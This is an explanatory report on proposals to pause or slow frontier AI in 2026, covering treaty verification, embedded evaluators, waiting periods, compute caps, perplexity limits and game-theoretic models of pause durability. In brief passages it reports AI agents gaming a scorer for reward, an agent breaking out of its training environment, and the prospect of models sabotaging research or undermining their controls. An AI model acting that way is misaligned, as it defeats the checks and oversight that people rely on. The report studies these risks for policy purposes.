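Inspectors who could catch cheating would also see a lot of information worth stealing. Before a medium-sized training run, for example, they would read the developer's code and training data. Data centres also hold customers' private information, and some data centres belong to armed forces or intelligence agencies and may have nothing to do with AI.

Scher and colleagues suggest several protections. Inspectors would examine code and data under supervision, with a record of what they opened, and couldn't take data or storage devices away. Military sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. They concede that other members might find this unfair. It would also mean lighter physical inspection where a government would be most likely to hide a secret project. Automated code review looks more promising because it could flag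 a forbidden training method in a program without showing the program to anyone.

The draft treaty's confidentiality rules have an exception that would require its technical body to pass everything it learned to both the United States and China. The rules would therefore do little to protect American and Chinese companies' secrets from the other country's government. Only methods that keep inspectors from collecting those secrets could do that, and most of these methods still need development.

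### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some AI companies have begun, without a treaty, to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. The point about timing is correct, but Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has an interest in the argument because it has since become an embedded evaluator.

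In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading company give evaluators offices, access badges and laptops, and committed Anthropic to doing it alone if necessary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei had bank supervisors in mind, and the US government has similarly kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. In banking and nuclear power, though, the inspectors work for a regulator and the company can't send them away.

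Anthropic gave its first embedded evaluators, a team from METR, employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company supplies their equipment and workspace, and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

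In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

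The same day, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's judgment that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it.

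In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Their access is limited in time and subject. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that they are allowed to tell the public the limits they worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

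NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described this as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do any of it. Both companies' schemes are voluntary, which is their main weakness.

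Gyges (2026) had raised the problem in September, before either company announced its terms. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argued that METR had too few staff, that it was too close to the people it was checking, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. The October terms answer part of this criticism by denying Anthropic a veto over reports, but they don't give METR the power to stop anything, and Anthropic takes part voluntarily.

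Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a law on frontier AI. Such a law would make the evaluators most independent if it also stopped companies from choosing them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the evaluators need enough resources, and that their findings must influence the company's decisions, or the scheme "may not amount to much".

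Even a strong domestic scheme would not be enough for a treaty. China's government is unlikely to trust an American nonprofit's word about an American company, especially if the company has redacted the evidence. The draft treaty would have the United States and China supply their own auditors to high-risk organisations. Those auditors could still learn from today's pilots what access they need and how a company might mislead them.

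### Responding to a violation

A country that suspected cheating would first ask for an explanation. Under the draft treaty, the accused government would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Executive Council then found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. This procedure might work against most countries, but not against the United States or China, because either could veto a finding against itself.

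Article XII of the draft covers what happens if these steps fail. Members would normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. After that, a member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips, or disable or destroy the facility by military force. Countries that had never joined could also be targets. A member could apparently act without the Council's prior approval, but it would have to publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and it couldn't use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would agree not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards.

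Countries that left the treaty could face the same measures. A departing member would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its larger AI clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to enforce. Sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

An attack on a data centre could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to prevent, and Scher and colleagues describe such attacks as escalatory in their draft. They argue that states will defend themselves against a mortal threat whatever a treaty's terms, so it is safer to write down in advance when force is acceptable and where it must stop. They think clear rules would deter cheating and make it harder to use the treaty as a pretext. They also expect that an attacker could usually shut down a data centre without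 much harm to people nearby. Their draft sets short deadlines for disputes so that members would have less reason to strike before a decision is reached.

Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, which the United States and Israel reportedly carried out together, the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case a stronger country attacked a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons. They are weak evidence of what would happen if the United States bombed a data centre in China, or the reverse. A promise not to retaliate would be very unreliable in that situation, and the leader deciding whether to strike would know it. The reply is therefore much more convincing for smaller countries than for the United States and China, whose compliance matters most.

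A government could also attack on mistaken evidence. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. A secret AI project would leave fewer physical traces than a nuclear or chemical weapons programme, so a government might have to decide whether to attack on even weaker evidence.

Scher and colleagues mention some less violent ways to stop a country that breaks the treaty, though they left them out of the draft. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently shut down the chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running. Members could also place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the treaty. Any of these would make a missile strike less likely to be needed. But each government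 would have to trust its rival not to switch off its AI during an unrelated dispute, and hackers would have a strong incentive to attack the switches.

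## What kinds of pause or slowdown are proposed, and how much time would each buy?

A treaty between the United States and China could take a long time to negotiate, so much of the debate in late 2026 was about ways of slowing AI that one country, or even one company, could start alone. People often call all of them a pause, although they stop very different things:

| Proposal | What stops | What continues |
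|---|---|---|
| Full pause | Training and research that would make frontier AI more capable | Use of existing models |
| Ban on superintelligence alone | Building AI that far surpasses humans | Improvement of AI below that level |
| Pacing | Nothing completely | Training, research and release, but more slowly |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later models, for a set time | Research with older models, and sale of the new one |
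| Cap on research compute | Research beyond a set share of a company's computing power | Service to customers, and research within the cap |
| Proof of safety | Training or release of models that fail a safety review | Training and release of models that pass |

Waiting periods and caps on research compute are both ways of pacing.

### Where each proposal draws the line

Before governments can pause frontier AI, they have to set a limit on how capable AI systems may become. *AI breakout time* (2026), an essay on how to enforce a pause, describes two ways to freeze development at today's frontier. Each company could stop at its own current level, or the companies that are behind could catch up with the leader before everyone stopped.

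The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests a simple way to enforce a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, which would leave none for training. Progress would not stop entirely, because companies might stockpile training data and engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

A ban on superintelligence alone, which the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for, would in theory let companies go on improving ordinary AI. But an enforceable ban might stop nearly as much as a full pause, because nobody knows how far below superintelligence the safe limit lies. For this reason, the MIRI draft treaty would forbid training runs of a size that many companies have already exceeded.

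A cap on research compute would let companies keep training models, but with far fewer chips. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company would have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since most projects involve both. The Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with a few exceptions. A company that secretly used the safety share to improve its models would then be spending its own computing power on improvements its rivals could copy. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, and researchers would then learn less about the models built with those methods.

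This kind of cap also loosens as a company buys chips. If the company's computing power grew twentyfold, 5% of the new total would equal everything it has today. The Project would have officials measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the shares, so the cap would depend on good measurements.

The most demanding idea is to require developers to prove their systems are safe. Developers in some other industries have to write a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. For AI, the Project imagines outside assessors with employee-level access who would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover. A company whose risk was too high would have to slow down or add safeguards.

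The Project's illustration starts from a 75% chance of takeover if companies develop AI at full speed for 18 months. It assumes that regulation could cut this to around 40% without letting China overtake the United States. With three leading companies, that means limiting the risk to roughly 1% per company per month. Over 54 company-months, the chance of avoiding takeover would be 0.99⁵⁴, or about 0.58, which leaves a 42% chance of takeover. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, the monthly limit would have to fall to about 0.6% to keep the total around 40%. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

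Nobody can yet measure the risk of an AI takeover to within a percentage point, so these limits would depend on the assessors' judgment. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. Over the summer the Project thought a well-run version of this system would be ideal. By December it was arguing that safety cases were not the right way to pace AI for now and preferred caps on research compute, which are cruder but easier to check.

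### From an outside petition to a plan from inside the industry

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted companies to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused to pause. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. No leading company stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium.

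Later that year, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, tied the pause to test results instead of set dates. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause related research and notify the others, who would pause too. They would resume only after analysing the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. Nobody would have to stop until there was evidence of danger, but the scheme would work only if the tests detected the danger and developers reported failures to their competitors.

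More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. It asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but left open when those tools should be used. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported that critics quickly called the signatories naive about China and accused them of virtue signalling. Some asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work it could stop on its own.

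In September, Amodei offered a more specific plan with three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order. The first was for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei warned that some such agreements would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify it.

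Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. Altman, who had welcomed the first step, told the UN Security Council the same month that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Constantin adds that OpenAI said it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models that month because an agent had broken out of its closed training environment.

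### What Anthropic offered in November

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, turned the plan into five principles for a law on frontier AI:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Companies would admit embedded evaluators.
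- A speed limit would prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding.
- Government and industry would pace the frontier more generally.

He would also let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm it carelessly caused.

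The most novel part is the speed limit, which would make a company wait before using a new model to develop future ones. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could later lengthen substantially. A company that finished a model much better at designing experiments than its last one could sell it at once, but its researchers would have to keep using the old model for development until the wait ended. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which engineers lower into a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction from running away.

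The AI Futures Project had suggested a stricter version in the summer, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The public would then get each model before its developer could use it to build the next one. The rule would also delay when an AI system could sabotage research or secretly shape its successor to share its aims. It would slow progress most if AI research was accelerating fast, so people who doubt that it will would have little reason to object. To enforce the rule, auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research.

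As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, which is less than even the shorter 60-day wait. When a model advances the frontier, the company will wait that long before using it for research on improving later models. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed the time mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

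### How much time these measures would buy

Two groups used the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress to estimate how much delay a waiting period would cause. Lifland (2026) published the Project's own figures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* the day after Amodei's essay. Gould and Bostock (2026) followed a day later with *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, which looks at the delay to superintelligence.

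| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The first two columns of delays are Lifland's and the last is Gould and Bostock's. The delays are longer for later milestones because companies would have to wait again after each new model. But the total delay is less than the sum of the waits, because research continues during each one. Gould and Bostock explain that a company would keep doing research with its best earlier model, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

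Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could perhaps avoid his version by improving its models in many small steps. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that companies follow it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Lifland stresses that his estimates are the middle of very wide ranges.

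The two sets of results broadly agree, but that is weak confirmation because both come from the same model. No company had yet run a waiting period whose effect anyone could measure. The figures are most useful for comparing proposals and much less reliable for forecasting how many days each would gain.

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. The effect is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic did not stop its research. Staff can keep improving training methods while the big run waits, so the model they eventually train may be better than the one they would have started in November. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right,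 since six weeks may set Anthropic back against its competitors without much changing when dangerous AI arrives. The delay could still be worthwhile if the company actually makes its weights harder to steal.

None of these measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about twice its length. At that ratio, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. The wait may need to be longer, because the 14-day wait produced a delay of more than two and a half times its length, which suggests that each extra day of waiting adds less delay.

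### How long the United States could slow down alone

During a longer wait, Chinese companies could catch up. Scher and colleagues expected the nearest one to do so about six months after an American pause. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at only four to eight months but thinks catching up would take about a year, because Chinese companies would have less to copy if American companies stopped. Chinese companies learn a great deal from American ones by training on the outputs of American models and using methods that American researchers discovered.

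On either estimate, the United States could impose a 60- to 90-day waiting period without losing its lead, but not a slowdown of several years. The Project therefore expects national rules to buy a year at most, while an international agreement could buy years and possibly decades. It still recommends starting with national rules, because China's government might choose to follow. If it didn't, the United States could speed up again before China overtook it. This assumes that American officials would know how close China was and would end the slowdown in time.

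### OpenAI's limits and the problem of measuring ability

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what AI models were doing.

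The plan is closer to a series of conditional pauses than to a steady slowdown, because companies could develop AI at full speed until they reached a limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. But as Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

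For a yardstick, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week earlier, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued that most of the methods used to build modern AI draw on an intelligence that comes from one simple process, learning to predict a very large body of text. Perplexity measures progress in that process directly. For a text of N tokens, the formula is:

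perplexity = (probability the model gives the text)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each actual next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

A perplexity limit has an advantage over the compute thresholds in the MIRI draft, which allow more capable models every year as algorithms improve. Algorithms that improve prediction also lower perplexity, so a perplexity limit would account for the improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who makes this point, though he doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing.

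Comparing models from different companies is harder. Models split text into tokens differently, and this alone changes the score. Suppose two models both give a sentence a probability of one in a million. If one model splits the sentence into six tokens, its perplexity is 10. If the other splits it into three, its perplexity is 100, although the two predicted the sentence equally well. Companies could fix this by measuring per character instead of per token, but they would also have to test their models on the same text and make sure that no model had seen it in training.

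A more serious weakness is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well, to teach it to solve scientific problems, write code and behave helpfully. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's published scores as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have done almost nothing to prevent GPT-5.2. Pretraining has since improved quickly again, and the scores had improved a lot by GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned whether this pattern results from how OpenAI measured the scores, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

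Anthropic replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks a limit based on loss has drawbacks that a complete pacing system would have to offset, and he notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would therefore leave companies free to use more reinforcement learning instead, which could make models less safe. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for a high score, and many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to get one by fooling the scorer.

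Perplexity also has no obvious connection to how a model's abilities compare with people's, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. After seeing the scores, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator could forbid models below a certain perplexity without knowing whether they would be slightly or vastly better than people at, say, hacking. Tests of specific abilities would partly solve this problem, and Pachocki did propose combining loss with other measurements. The exchange was still unusual, because leading companies rarely publish figures that reveal so much about their progress to competitors.

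### What to do with the extra time

Amodei thinks researchers could use extra time far better now than in 2023, when studying the alignment of AI models was, he says, like learning human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, time gained later, when models are more capable, should be even more useful. The AI Futures Project agrees, and adds that more capable AI could help with alignment and government. Its own cap on research compute would gain most of its time early, while AI was still comparatively weak, which it considers a flaw. A waiting period would gain more of its time late. But mistakes made while studying more capable models would do more damage, and those models may be able to sabotage the research.

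Companies could also waste the time, because a waiting period doesn't require anyone to do safety research. Staff could spend the whole wait improving capabilities with the older model, which the Project's 25% minimum for safety research is meant to prevent. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley credited Anthropic with moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Another commenter asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement, though the embedded evaluators might be able to.

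The larger disagreement is over how much time alignment needs. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei says little about such an agreement in his second essay, and Lifland infers that Amodei thinks the United States could do most of what is needed alone. Neither has much direct evidence, since nobody has aligned a superintelligence or shown how long it would take.

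### Is slowing down enough?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei's offer of 14-day waits is hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who doesn't know where the edge is and proposes to slow down when the only sensible thing is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for AI to escape human control. Six 14-day waits would then gain only 84 days, even if nobody made progress during them.

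That sum is an upper limit, as Häggström intends. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days is less than half of it because research continues during each wait. The modelling therefore strengthens his complaint that the offer is too small. It doesn't settle whether companies should stop, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is and on what their rivals would do.

Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do. He particularly objects that Anthropic recommends a 60- to 90-day wait but won't adopt one alone. He thinks a leading company should stop unilaterally and use the decision to alert the public.

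RogerDearnaley, in the comment on StanislavKrym's post, also defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone, using illustrative numbers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic develops AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a less careful company does. Anthropic would then make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the other companies would carry on unchanged, whereas Häggström wants a company to stop publicly because he hopes that this would change what everyone else does. The argument also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, which its leaders have an incentive to believe.

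Amodei's broader defence is that a careful company at the front can pull the industry towards better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says other companies become much more interested in a safety practice when job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. He also admits that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by being ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a poor trade because even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say in that passage what evidence would persuade him.

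Lifland would pause AI research sooner than Amodei would, but might let it resume. He wants the United States to stop as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing. This plan addresses Häggström's objection better than a 14-day wait does, but the United States would have to give up part of its lead before it knew whether China would agree.

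### Would a slowdown protect the leading companies?

Some critics of the July letter saw it as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable because leading companies that agree on how fast to improve their models no longer have to fear that one of them will pull ahead, and new rivals may have to pay for auditors and safety reviews before they have much revenue. Amodei himself says a benefit of coordinated pacing is that it would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

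How a pause would affect which companies lead depends heavily on its design. If governments froze every company at its current level, they would preserve today's ranking while the freeze lasted. If they let slower companies catch up first, the leaders would lose their advantage. A waiting period only for frontier models would also help trailing companies, because they could keep using their newest models for research.

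Capping research compute at the same percentage for every company would favour the largest. With a 5% limit, a company with a million chips could still use 50,000 of them to improve its models, while a company with 20,000 chips could use only 1,000. The risk with safety reviews is that assessors might be lenient towards a company with political connections.

Governments could reduce these problems by writing the rules themselves, exempting companies well behind the frontier, and letting smaller developers catch up to the agreed limit. The exemption would need an upper bound, since a small company with a very efficient method could become dangerous without appearing to be a leader. Any rule that lets competitors catch up also leaves more companies near the limit to monitor.

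## How long could a pause last, and what would end it?

Most people who want a pause want a long one. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt until researchers had developed proper safeguards, which they think could take decades. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. An agreement that works well in its first year may not last that long, even if neither government changes its mind about the danger.

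### Why a pause weakens with time

A ban on building more capable models doesn't by itself stop factories from making chips. The more chips a country has, the less time it needs to train a forbidden model in secret. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) places the threefold yearly fall cited in the MIRI draft at the low end of published estimates, which go up to 60-fold. At 60-fold a year, the requirement falls tenfold in less than seven months.

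*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though very low caps might slow it somewhat.

A country could keep the same lead over its rival throughout a pause and still become less secure, because it would have less and less time to notice cheating and respond.

### How long would two rivals cooperate?

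In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, uses game theory to work out when this loss of time would make a pause collapse. Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Their computing power keeps doubling every six months, but their capacity for research doubles only once a year because extra chips bring diminishing returns.

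The follower has two ways to advance. It can do its own research, or it can learn from the leader through diffusion, the spread of knowledge by routes such as publication or theft. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. That is why catching a leader that has stopped takes longer than the lead itself. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the formula is:

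catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops, and ln is the natural logarithm. If u is 4, the right-hand side is 5 × ln 5 ÷ 4, or about 2, so a six-month lead lasts about 12 months.

In Gan's full example, where research speeds up as AI improves, a follower that starts cheating when the pause begins also needs 12 months to catch up. But its research benefits from every new chip, so it needs only 8.6 months if it waits a year before cheating, and 5.7 months if it waits two years.

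Whether either country would cheat depends on what it stands to gain. Gan gives each country a score of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one races undetected while the other pauses, it scores 3.2 and the other scores 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Monitoring can change this, because a country that discovers the cheating in time restarts its own programme, and both end up with 1.0.

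For cooperation to hold, monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating a bad gamble:

findings per month ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ response window ≈ 0.383 ÷ response window

The response window is the number of months in which discovering cheating would still be useful. If the follower cheats, Gan sets the window equal to the catch-up time minus any delay in restarting. The left-hand side is the rate at which monitoring would uncover cheating.

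Monitoring also has to cost each country no more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. Gan sets the cost at 27 for each finding per month, so neither country will fund more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056, findings per month. With that much monitoring, deterrence needs a response window of at least 6.89 months. After 18.9 months, the follower's catch-up time falls to that level, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth.

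Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a great deal:

| Change to the example | Cooperation holds through month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
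| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, and no diffusion | Never holds |

The gains from safety research and cheaper monitoring are separate. The 25.5-month figure assumes monitoring at full cost, and the 31.8-month figure assumes no extra safety research. Combining the gains would not change the date in this example, because Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, and by month 31.8 a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before everyone restarted.

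Equal safety research extends the pause by making it more valuable. In the game, it cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 6.8% while both countries cooperate, but it doesn't slow down a country that cheats.

### How much the dates depend on assumptions

Gan says that the values assigned to survival and control of the future in the game aren't based on evidence. The cost of monitoring is also invented. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan inferred the importance of diffusion from them rather than measuring it. The dates are therefore illustrations, not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

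One of Gan's checks shows how fragile they are. In the main example, the chance of catastrophe is 40% if both countries race, but the AI Futures Project's figures imply about 80%. At that level of danger, a leader who discovered cheating would rather stay paused and lose than race. The follower would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it from cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat believable, but cooperation would then last only until month 10.4. The more dangerous a leader thinks a race would be, the less its threat to race may deter cheating.

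The game also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. Yet if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader did nothing for the whole 36 months, the leader would still reach the most advanced level first after restarting. Cheating would therefore be worthwhile only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack.

Deterrence in this sense is also a low standard. Monitoring that is just good enough to make cheating unattractive would catch it in time in only 32% of cases, so a government that cheated anyway, through recklessness or miscalculation, would usually succeed. A treaty like the MIRI draft, which can't tolerate a single failure, would need far more monitoring than Gan's countries are willing to undertake.

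The direction of the result is much more convincing than the dates. The response window shrinks in every version of Gan's model that starts with one, and doubling the time AI takes to advance barely changes the outcome. The window shrinks because computing power grows, so an agreement that froze the stock of chips would largely remove the problem in the model. The MIRI draft's optional cap on chip production could do this. Plan A would let chips accumulate and make AI research public, which would narrow the gap between the two countries. Gan finds that agreements between near-equals are harder to sustain. If a 12-month lead were decisive, two equal countries would cooperate for only 12.4 months, but Plan A's pause is meant to last five years.

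### What governments could lose by waiting

In August 2026, Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, found several trends that could prevent a government that doesn't want a pause today from ordering one later.

The most serious threat to a pause is the creation of a dangerous model, which Barnett defines broadly enough to include one that could automate much of AI research. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary portable hard drive. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor the people who run AI as well as the much smaller number who train it.

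Better algorithms are also almost impossible to take back. Companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to spread a training run over many distant sites, which would help a secret project avoid building one large, visible data centre. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly through smuggling and legal sales. Barnett thinks governments could, with difficulty, reverse some of this.

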